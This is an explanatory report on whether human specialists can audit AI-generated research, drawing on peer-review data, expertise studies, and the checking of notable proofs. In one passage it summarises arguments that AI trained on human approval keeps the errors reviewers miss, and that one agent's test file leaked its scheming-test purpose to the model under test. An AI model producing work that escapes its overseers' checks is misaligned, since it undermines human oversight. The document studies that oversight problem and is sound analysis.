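# What studies of expertise and peer review predict about humans auditing AI-generated research

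## What auditing AI-generated research involves and how it is measured

In an audit, a person checks whether a piece of research is correct and supports its claims. Scientists have always done this for one another, in seminars and referee reports and by trying to build on published results. AI systems now produce a growing share of research, writing proofs, running experiments and drafting papers at the frontier of several fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in a single OpenAI release on 6 October 2026.

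Frontier research is work whose correctness or worth only specialists in its subfield can assess. The auditor pool for a result is everyone able and free to judge it. It excludes experts who have stopped reading papers and willing graduate students from neighboring fields.

### The argument for a shortage of auditors

The worry about human audits comes down to an argument in five steps:

1. Only specialists can judge frontier work.
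2. Specialists are few.
3. Each of them finds only some of the errors in what they read.
4. AI output grows faster than their number.
5. So much AI-generated research goes unchecked, or gets a bad check.

Many people already accept the conclusion. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a set of case studies of research done with Google's Gemini models, predicts that the bottleneck of science will move from producing ideas to verifying them. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns of a proof overload, in which results arrive faster than people can review them. But these are mostly forecasts, and the premises are easier to test one at a time.

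Studies of expertise can show whether outsiders are able to judge frontier work, because they compare the verdicts of people at different distances from a field. The practices of AI companies are weaker evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can write checkable proofs in specialised areas. OpenAI had every reason to announce a full score, but *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

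Measuring how few specialists there are requires counting them in each subfield. Journals' records of who agrees to review are a rough substitute. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a major submission system in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, which would keep the number of reviews about the same. This suggests that the supply of reviewing has roughly stopped growing, rather than that it is shrinking.

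The claim that each reviewer finds only some errors is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many each reviewer reports. Studies of agreement between reviewers also help, because if two reviewers disagree about whether a paper is correct, one of them must be wrong.

The evidence for growth comes from publishing statistics. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Over much of the twentieth century, the volume of scientific publication grew by 4–6% a year. These totals include both human and AI-written work, so they indicate the load on reviewers but not how much of it AI caused. The number of reviewers can grow too. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, main-track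 submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) puts the number of reviewers at more than 20,000, close to one per paper. That count does not show how many reviewers were able to judge the papers they were assigned.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking available per manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of its previous level, unless institutions add screening or other resources. This would happen even if people could understand every paper. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight long before experts become unable to understand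 it.

Achim argues that reviewer capacity may not even stay fixed. In his economic model of peer review, researchers know how good they are, but the editor sees only the scope of each submission. As long as ambitious papers take a lot of work to write, weak researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate strong ones, so scope helps the editor tell them apart. As papers become easier to produce, this signal weakens. The editor has to demand more and more scope to keep the groups separate, and broader papers take longer to check. Past some threshold, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge than before. Reviewers in the model give time according to how much good it does, so they give less of it, or at best no more. If the editor can observe quality directly, easier production never lowers reviewer capacity or verified knowledge, and can raise both. The model is theoretical and hasn't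 been fitted to data, but it implies something the five steps leave implicit, that a shortage of auditors hurts much more when nobody can easily tell which papers deserve their time.

The conclusion does not follow from the fourth step alone. Output can grow faster than the number of specialists and still be checked if machines take over enough of the checking or make each specialist faster. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* itself proposes this remedy, citing a case in which an AI model found subtle flaws in an advanced cryptography proof. So the argument also needs evidence about what machine-checked proofs and AI assistants can do and what they leave for people to check.

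### How an audit differs from neighbouring kinds of check

In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, the political scientist Ryan Briggs separates three questions a reader can ask about a scientific claim: whether the claim is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly and read the tests correctly, and whether new data would give a similar result. An audit deals with the first two.

Briggs points out that journal peer review both judges claims and filters papers for attention. Editors want to know whether a paper is new and whether anyone will care about it, as well as whether its claims hold up. A rejection may therefore mean that the referee found a flaw in the argument or just found it dull. Anyone who wants to learn about audits from peer review has to look beyond accept-or-reject decisions to the errors that reviewers did or did not report.

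Replication tests whether a result holds in new data, which cost the same to collect whether a person or a machine wrote the original paper. A paper can pass a flawless audit and still fail to replicate because its sample was unlucky. Reproduction, in which a second team reruns the original code on the original data, lies between auditing and replication. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues of 103 teams assessing reproducibility, in which teams without AI reached 94%. Reviewers score much lower at spotting errors by reading. Both results can hold because code can run and give the published number even when the analysis is wrong.

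In formal verification, someone (these days often an AI system) writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original mathematical claim. If it doesn't, the result is a misformalisation, a correct proof of something else. Four days after OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Formal verification is mostly unavailable outside mathematics. Experimental science has no equivalent, as The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* observes, and has to rely on statistics, preregistration (fixing the analysis before seeing the data) and randomised experiments.

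Bodkin and colleagues use the word "audit" in a different sense. They propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which the staff responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research explain it to an independent examiner without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. These audits examine how well the staff understand the research, whereas an ordinary audit examines the research itself.

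### Peer review as a stand-in

Peer review and auditing AI-generated research share the same central task, in which a specialist reads a stranger's paper and tries to work out whether to believe it. Peer review also has decades of data, which auditing AI-generated research lacks, because journals have long run it at scale and it produces reports, scores and decisions. Researchers can study these records directly. For example, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose reviews were public and had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviewers. Researchers can also run experiments on peer review, by planting errors in papers or by sending one paper to two separate panels.

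In some respects, studies of peer review probably understate how well auditors can perform, because referees split their attention between correctness, novelty and interest, and fit reviewing around other duties. An auditor with a single question and enough time to answer it might well catch more errors.

Other differences may make errors in AI-generated research harder to spot than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons to expect this in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The main one is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Where human judgement is reliable, this training removes errors. On a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria of success on which human judgement is systematically flawed, it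 removes the errors that people notice and keeps the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test of whether a model schemes and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so a whole batch of papers can contain the same error.

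These are arguments more than measurements, and they apply less to what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. For fuzzy tasks, where experts agree less reliably, they are a serious reason to treat detection rates from peer review as optimistic.

Some evidence suggests that the usual cues have also begun to mislead. Achim cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that more sophisticated writing goes with publication success in human-written manuscripts, but with lower success in manuscripts written with the help of a language model. A referee who takes good prose as a sign of careful work will therefore be wrong more often than before. The quantity of material behind a paper matters too, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or track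 down every source and assumption behind a conclusion.

### Detection, false alarms and agreement

Two rates describe how good a reviewer is. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly faults. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who faults every paper detects every error but also faults all the sound work. To measure either rate, researchers must know which papers are wrong, which is why many studies use planted errors.

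Inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent reviewers of the same work agree, is easier to measure because it requires no knowledge of the truth. For the same reason, it cannot show that the reviewers are right, since they may agree because they missed the same errors. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree, but reviewers who don't know the answer will sometimes agree by guessing. According to McHugh, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed this out and devised a correction for it, Cohen's kappa.

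Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 papers, with these (made-up) results:

| | B faults the paper | B passes the paper | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A faults the paper | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| A passes the paper | 8 | 78 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 78 = 84 papers. If each had picked 14 papers to fault at random, they would still have agreed on about 76, because 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.759. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

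κ = (0.84 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.34

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Negative values mean they agree less often than chance predicts. If the reviewers had still agreed on 84 of the 100 papers but each had faulted half of them, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on how common faults are as well as on the reviewers.

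This happened in the study by Kim and colleagues, where a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28, because most criticisms were correct and chance agreement was therefore high. Kim and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82. By the usual labels, agreement on the same ratings is "fair" under kappa and "almost perfect" under AC1. Kappa still matters for audits, because their purpose is to find serious errors, which are rare. In the table above, at least one reviewer faults 22 papers, but both fault only 6 of those.

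This form of kappa suits categorical verdicts. For scores, such as marks out of ten, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works rather than between the raters.

ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + variance from raters and noise)

If papers differ in merit with a variance of 1 and the raters add a variance of 2, the ICC is 1/3, and a single score depends more on the rater and the occasion than on the paper. The ICC has several versions. If one reviewer marks every paper two points lower than a colleague does, both still rank the papers in the same order. The "consistency" version ignores this difference, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all the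 single-score versions side by side, because a gap between them is a sign that some raters are systematically harsher.

### What a pass is worth in an invented subfield

An invented example helps show the practical value of these rates. A subfield has 60 qualified people who each spend 8 hours a month checking papers. One careful read of a paper takes 20 hours. AI systems write 100 papers a month in the subfield, and 20 of them contain one serious error each.

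The 60 people have 480 hours a month between them, enough for 24 careful reads. Set that limit aside and suppose that every paper somehow gets one careful read. Let the detection rate be 0.29, about what journal reviewers managed when researchers planted major errors in manuscripts, and let the false alarm rate be 0.10. The reviewers then catch 0.29 × 20 = 5.8 of the flawed papers and wrongly fault 0.10 × 80 = 8 of the sound ones:

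| | Reviewer faults it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious error | 5.8 | 14.2 | 20 |
| Sound | 8.0 | 72.0 | 80 |
| Total | 13.8 | 86.2 | 100 |

Of every 100 papers, reviewers flag 13.8, and 5.8 of those (42%) have a serious error. Of the 86.2 papers that pass, 14.2 (16.5%) have one too. The chance that a given paper had a serious error was 20% before review, so passing a review that takes a specialist twenty hours lowers it by 3.5 percentage points.

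The same calculation works for any starting error rate if one uses odds. A pass multiplies the odds of a serious error by (1 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.79, and a flag multiplies them by 0.29 / 0.10, or 2.9. A pass is therefore very weak evidence that a paper is sound. A flag is more useful because it more than doubles the probability of an error, even though most flagged papers are sound.

The false alarm rate of 0.10 is the less certain of the two inputs. The nearest empirical figures come from Kim and colleagues, whose scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer correct, and 79.1% of those by its worst. That leaves between 8% and 21% wrong. But a review contains several criticisms, most of which don't allege a fatal mistake, so these figures are only a rough guide to the share of sound papers wrongly faulted. If the true false alarm rate were 0.20, only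 27% of flagged papers would be flawed, and the chance of a serious error after a pass would be 18.2%. With no false alarms at all, that chance would still be 15.1%. Reducing it much further requires a better detection rate. To bring it down to 5%, with false alarms still at 0.10, a reviewer would have to catch about 81% of the serious errors.

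## Who can judge a frontier result, and how many such people there are

The invented subfield has 60 people able to check its papers. Whether that number is realistic depends on how well experts can judge work outside their own specialty. If a good physicist can judge most of chemistry, almost any result has thousands of potential auditors, and the only difficulty is persuading them to do it. If expertise is narrow, some results may have only a dozen.

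### How far expertise carries

Psychologists have studied this closely in chess, where ratings measure skill unusually well. Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves and looked no further ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. They also had a striking advantage in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, they could rebuild it almost perfectly, while players below master level did much worse.

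In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. From middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but that each of a master's items is a familiar group of four or five pieces. On this account, a master has an ordinary memory but knows a very large number of chess patterns, which would not help in judging a biology paper.

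The finding about random boards came from only three players and turned out to be too strong. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 45 studies of chess players, musicians, programmers and others. Experts remembered shuffled material better than novices in 49 of 55 samples. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for unpublished null results. Their explanation is that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even in shuffled material, and experts know more of them. This explanation fits Chase and Simon's theory, and the result gives no sign that expertise transfers between fields, since the shuffled material came from the experts' own field.

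Even within chess, experts are stronger in the openings they specialize in. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), expert players remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* equates this to a grandmaster playing like a master outside her usual openings. A master would still beat nearly everyone, so if research works the same way, an auditor from a neighboring subfield is worse than a specialist but still useful.

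The loss is much larger between whole sciences. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, built in late 2023 to test AI systems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent over half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. These outsiders included scientists. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI says the experts tried one another's questions, so physicists' answers could show how hard the chemistry questions were.

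GPQA's human comparison still holds, although GPQA is no longer a useful test of AI (Burnham thinks models had saturated it by the winter of 2025). The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because GPQA deliberately uses questions that a web search wouldn't answer. But an auditor of a frontier result is in a similar position, since nobody has published an answer to look up.

### Doing research and being able to discuss it

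The chess and GPQA studies measure how well people perform in a field. An auditor only has to judge research, not produce it, which may take less expertise. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do research in a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently without being able to do research in it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with researchers in the field for years.

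The sociologist Harry Collins used himself as an example. He had been following gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and by the 2000s he could discuss their work with them over dinner, although he couldn't do a calculation or help build the apparatus. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he tested this. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the sociologist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

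Around 2015 Collins ran a more informative version, after his contact with the field had fallen off. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work all answered eight new questions. Several groups of people then marked the answers without names, with a maximum of 32 points:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 physicists from other specialties | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew the work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
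| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists, same department | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew the work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |

The first column shows that Collins could nearly pass and that physicists from other specialties could not. The comparison between columns matters more for auditing, because an auditor's work is much closer to marking answers than to writing them. Specialists' marks for their colleagues and for the social scientists differed by ten points. The gap was only four points when physicists from other specialties did the marking, and one of those two physicists marked almost at random. Social scientists with no connection to the field saw no difference between the two groups. With two to four markers in each column, the exact gaps mean little, but their order is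 what we would expect if the ability to recognise a good answer comes from contact with the field.

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a later book by Collins and Evans, takes the opposite view of peer review. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who can talk fluently about the subject, because the physicist can do mathematics, handle data and understand instruments. The reviewer also points out that Collins and Evans barred mathematical questions from the imitation game. This objection is fair, because the game tests whether someone can give and recognise good answers in conversation, and an error in a paper may be in an integral that would never come up in conversation. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) is right that referees and editors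 communicate through interactional expertise, but a referee has to work through the paper before having a judgement to communicate.

An auditor therefore seems to need both kinds of expertise. Checking a derivation takes contributory expertise in the method. The auditor also needs familiarity with the subfield to know which derivations are worth checking, which assumptions people have given up, and whether a result would matter if true. A non-researcher who is fluent in the subfield may have plenty of that familiarity.

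Familiarity with a field also goes out of date. One of the eight questions was why a future detector should sit underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of moving air, and he marked the physicists' answers down for giving a different one. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground caused by seismic noise were the more serious problem. In an audit, his mistake would have been a false alarm from someone who had known the field well for decades.

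Specialists also know which researchers their field trusts. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, published a paper linking his old data to gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel prize. When Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it, because by then no one in the field believed Weber. Knowing whom to trust saves specialists a great deal of time, but it will help them less with AI-generated research, at least at first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI credited its October 2026 manuscripts to the company, with no human authors. A reader can learn how reliable a model is, but one model may write on hundreds of topics and be reliable on only some.

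### Counting the auditors of one subfield

If only people close to a subfield can audit its results, we can estimate the number of available auditors by starting with everyone in the field and removing those who work in other subfields, are no longer active, have a conflict of interest, or would decline.

Suppose 60,000 people have published in the wider field over the past sixteen years, 3,000 of them in the invented subfield. We have real data on the share of authors who stay active. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, counted 15,153,100 authors in Scopus between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608, about 1%, published something every year. About 58% published in only one year of the period. Many of those were presumably students, doctors or engineers who wrote one paper and moved on to other work.

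Publishing every year is too strict a test of whether someone can judge a paper, and having published in two separate years is too lax. The next step is conflicts of interest. An AI-generated paper may have no human co-authors to exclude, but the pool still loses people who work for the company whose model wrote it, and people who were racing to prove the same thing. Suppose that this removes a quarter, and that a third of the rest are willing to check papers. The result depends heavily on what counts as active:

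| Who counts as active | Share of all authors | Out of 3,000 | After conflicts | Willing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published every year for 16 years | 1.0% | 30 | 22 | 7 |
| Published in every two-year period | 3.1% | 92 | 69 | 23 |
| Published in at least 8 of the 16 years | 8.2% | 246 | 185 | 62 |
| Published in at least 2 of the 16 years | 41.8% | 1,254 | 941 | 314 |

The 60 people in the example correspond to the third row. It's a reasonable middle choice, though it leaves out a postdoc with four good years of research and includes people who stopped publishing in 2004. The table mostly shows that the number of specialists can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on how "specialist" is defined. It also treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. Researchers who published every year appeared on 42% of all papers, so the most active people are likely to have the most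 conflicts as well.

Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016) were much more optimistic, concluding in *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* that science had enough reviewers. They estimated that biomedical journals needed about 1.8 million reviewers in 2015. If everyone who published a paper that year could review, 6.4 million people were available, 249% more than needed. If only first and last authors could, there were 2.1 million, 15% more than needed.

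That may well be right for the total, but their model allows any biomedical author to review any biomedical paper. A surplus of cardiologists doesn't help an editor who needs reviewers for a paper on protein folding. The estimate does rule out the claim that science as a whole had already run out of qualified people a decade ago. Any shortage at that time must have been limited to particular fields or caused by people's unwillingness to review.

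Kovanis and colleagues found that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. In *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014) compared the number of reviews each researcher wrote for four ecology journals with the number that the researcher's own submissions used. Depending on the assumptions, between 20% and 52% of researchers wrote less than half as many reviews as their submissions used. Given these figures, it is slightly generous to assume that a third of eligible people would be willing to take part.

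The example also assumes that each of the 60 specialists gives eight hours a month, which is 96 hours a year, or 5% of a full-time researcher's working time. Among biomedical researchers who did any peer review, 70% spent 1% or less of their research time on it, which is at most 19 hours a year for someone in full-time research. Only the top 5% spent 13% or more. Unless somebody pays them or relieves them of other duties, 60 real specialists would probably supply much less than 480 hours a month.

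### Three proofs and the people who checked them

Counts like these are rough, and for most papers nobody ever finds out how many people could have judged the result. The number became apparent in a few famous cases because the result was important enough that people searched for auditors.

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of argument and some three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assembled twelve referees, an extraordinary number for one paper. The journal had found enough able and willing people, but the work exhausted them. After about four years their chairman reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify all of it, especially the computer calculations.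 The journal published the argument in 2005, and Hales later led a project to check the whole proof by computer.

The abc conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* where *a* + *b* = *c*. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that claimed to prove it with a theory he had developed largely alone. Almost none of the many specialists in number theory were experts in this theory. Learning it took so long that most number theorists gave up, and those who said they understood it tended to have worked closely with Mochizuki.

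In 2018 two outsiders, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that one step had a gap they saw no way to repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. Three years later the papers appeared in a journal published by his own institute. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Many number theorists still regarded the conjecture as open.

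The funnel above counts the people able to judge a result, then removes those with conflicts of interest. With Mochizuki's proof, the people able to judge it were largely the ones with conflicts, because the surest way to learn the theory was from Mochizuki himself. The same can easily happen with research done inside one organisation that has its own methods and vocabulary, whether people or machines do it.

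The third case went much better. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this, using a construction from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the integers. Nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) confirmed and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, and each added comments.

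Those comments show that the check required knowledge of both the problem and algebraic number theory. Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom know the problem and its history well, and they could explain what the result was worth. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works on related problems, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. Daniel Litt had that background. Two OpenAI researchers had asked him to check the proof because he knew one of its main tools, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. But Litt considered the setting far from his own field and left it to others to judge how interesting the result was. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never come across the problem before.

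People who knew the method could therefore check the proof without knowing the problem, while specialists in the problem could say why the result mattered without following every step. If an audit had required one person who was expert in both, very few people could have done it. Bloom lists the unlikely conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction: working seriously on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persisting with exotic number systems, and knowing enough of the relevant theory to finish. Checking the finished proof required only the last of these. So when a proof is short and uses standard tools, far more people can audit the result than could have discovered it.

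This makes expertise look less restrictive than the GPQA scores suggest, but several things made this argument easier to check. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the verification went smoothly because a complete argument fits on a few pages and needs only one or two semesters of graduate number theory. He suspected that people would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument. The nine had produced this short version themselves, after working through the original.

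The problem was also one of the most famous in its area, so it was easy to interest good people in it. Liu says about half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had not been verified when they were released.

OpenAI also chose the people who checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company solicited the companion paper. This matters little here, because the proof is public and any number theorist can check it. When the work isn't public, readers depend entirely on the people given access to it.

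### When the specialists work for the lab

AI research has no general shortage of reviewers. But the research that the public most needs audited, such as a company's evidence that its newest model is safe, often involves private models, private code and experiments too expensive for a university. Many of the people who know how to train and test such models work at the few companies that build them. A company's own staff have a conflict of interest when they judge its research. Staff at rival companies have a different conflict, and they also lack access. Former employees may hold shares or have signed confidentiality agreements. Academics are often independent, but they can't examine a private model unless the company gives them access.

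Judging this kind of research also requires access, which may exclude more people than all the other requirements combined. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The group is half the size of the panel that refereed the Kepler proof, and Anthropic produces research all year round.

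A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send assessors into the company: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements enlarge the pool of qualified judges by giving specialists access that outsiders lack. But two of the leading AI companies turned partly to the same nonprofit, which shows how small the pool was. An assessor who needs a company's permission to do the work also has some reason to stay on good terms with it, which is a milder form of the problem with the abc proof.

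### What outsiders can check

Much of a careful audit doesn't need a specialist, though the discussion so far has assumed that all of it does. A statistician can tell whether a test suits the data without knowing the biology. A programmer can rerun the code and see whether it produces the published numbers. Anyone patient can check whether the references exist and support the sentences that cite them. If these people did their parts first, specialists could spend their time on the central argument, and a very large pool of people could do the rest.

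This is the best reply to the claim that too few people can audit frontier research, and it is partly right. But outsiders can do only the easier part of each of these checks. An outsider can confirm that every reference in a paper is real, but noticing a missing one requires knowing the literature. In the unit distance case, Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier work, which she and her co-authors knew. Similarly, a statistician may accept a control group that any specialist would reject.

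An outsider's approval is therefore weak evidence that the central claim is correct. Liu warns mathematicians that it is hard to tell when an AI system is wrong in an area they don't know well.

Help from outsiders would still be worth having. If they took over five of the twenty hours in a careful read, the 60 specialists in the invented subfield could read 32 of the 100 papers that arrive each month, instead of 24.

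## When expert judgement is accurate

An editor who has found a willing specialist in the right subfield still doesn't know whether the specialist's verdict will be correct. Experienced people judge much better than novices in some lines of work but only think they do in others, and psychologists have a fairly good account of why.

### Two conditions for trusting an expert

Gary Klein studied experts who do well under pressure, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which professional intuition goes wrong. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to the outcome, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those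 cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns have both reliable cues and prompt feedback. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who went through past cases with them found a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which mean the opposite in adults. A nurse who suspected an infection soon learned whether she was right. People who pick stocks lack reliable cues, because if public information predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it.

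Quick feedback doesn't help if it misleads. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

In the best-known failure of expert judgement, Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from political and economic experts, who after fifteen years had clearly done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that large-scale history is too complex to forecast. That is probably too sweeping for shorter-term forecasts. Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on national security topics, in which some people without access to classified information did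 as well as the experts or better. Most of its questions were resolved within about a year, so the forecasters could check their accuracy as they went.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. He found real skill among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The skilled groups mostly judge things that don't change, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out when they were wrong, while the others mostly judge how people will behave.

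Mathematicians and physicists are on the list of professions whose experts judge well, which is encouraging for audits of research. But three professions, including financial auditors, are on both that list and the list of those who judge poorly. Financial auditors judge hard data such as unpaid invoices well, but are much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A research auditor may likewise be reliable at checking a calculation but poor at judging whether an experiment measures what its authors think it does. The auditor's confidence won't show where their skill ends, because people feel confident when the evidence is coherent, even if it is weak.

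These conditions apply to intuition, not to checks such as recomputing an integral. But nobody can recompute everything in a long paper, so an auditor has to judge which steps look suspicious, and that judgement takes practice and feedback.

### How a reviewer finds out about a mistake

Reviewers get more feedback on their false alarms than on the errors they miss. If a reviewer faults sound work, the authors will usually object in their reply. A reviewer who misses an error learns of it only if someone else finds it and makes it public, and the reviewer happens to notice. We should therefore expect experience of peer review to teach people to avoid false alarms more than it teaches them to find errors.

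The speed of feedback depends on the field. If a referee thinks a proof has a gap, the author can usually fill it or admit it within weeks, and a proof checker can check a formal proof almost at once. Feedback in social science is much slower. SCORE, a US government-funded programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research, sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers and succeeded with 49%. A referee who approved one of the oldest papers waited about seventeen years for that result, and referees of the other 96% still have no such result. The feedback is also ambiguous, because a sound study can fail to replicate by chance.

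In the invented subfield, each of the 60 specialists has time for about five careful reads a year, and roughly one of those papers contains a serious error. With a detection rate of 0.29, the specialist misses that error about seven times in ten. Suppose someone later discovers a tenth of the missed errors and the reviewer always hears about it. Each specialist then learns of a miss about once every fifteen years, or perhaps only two or three times in a career.

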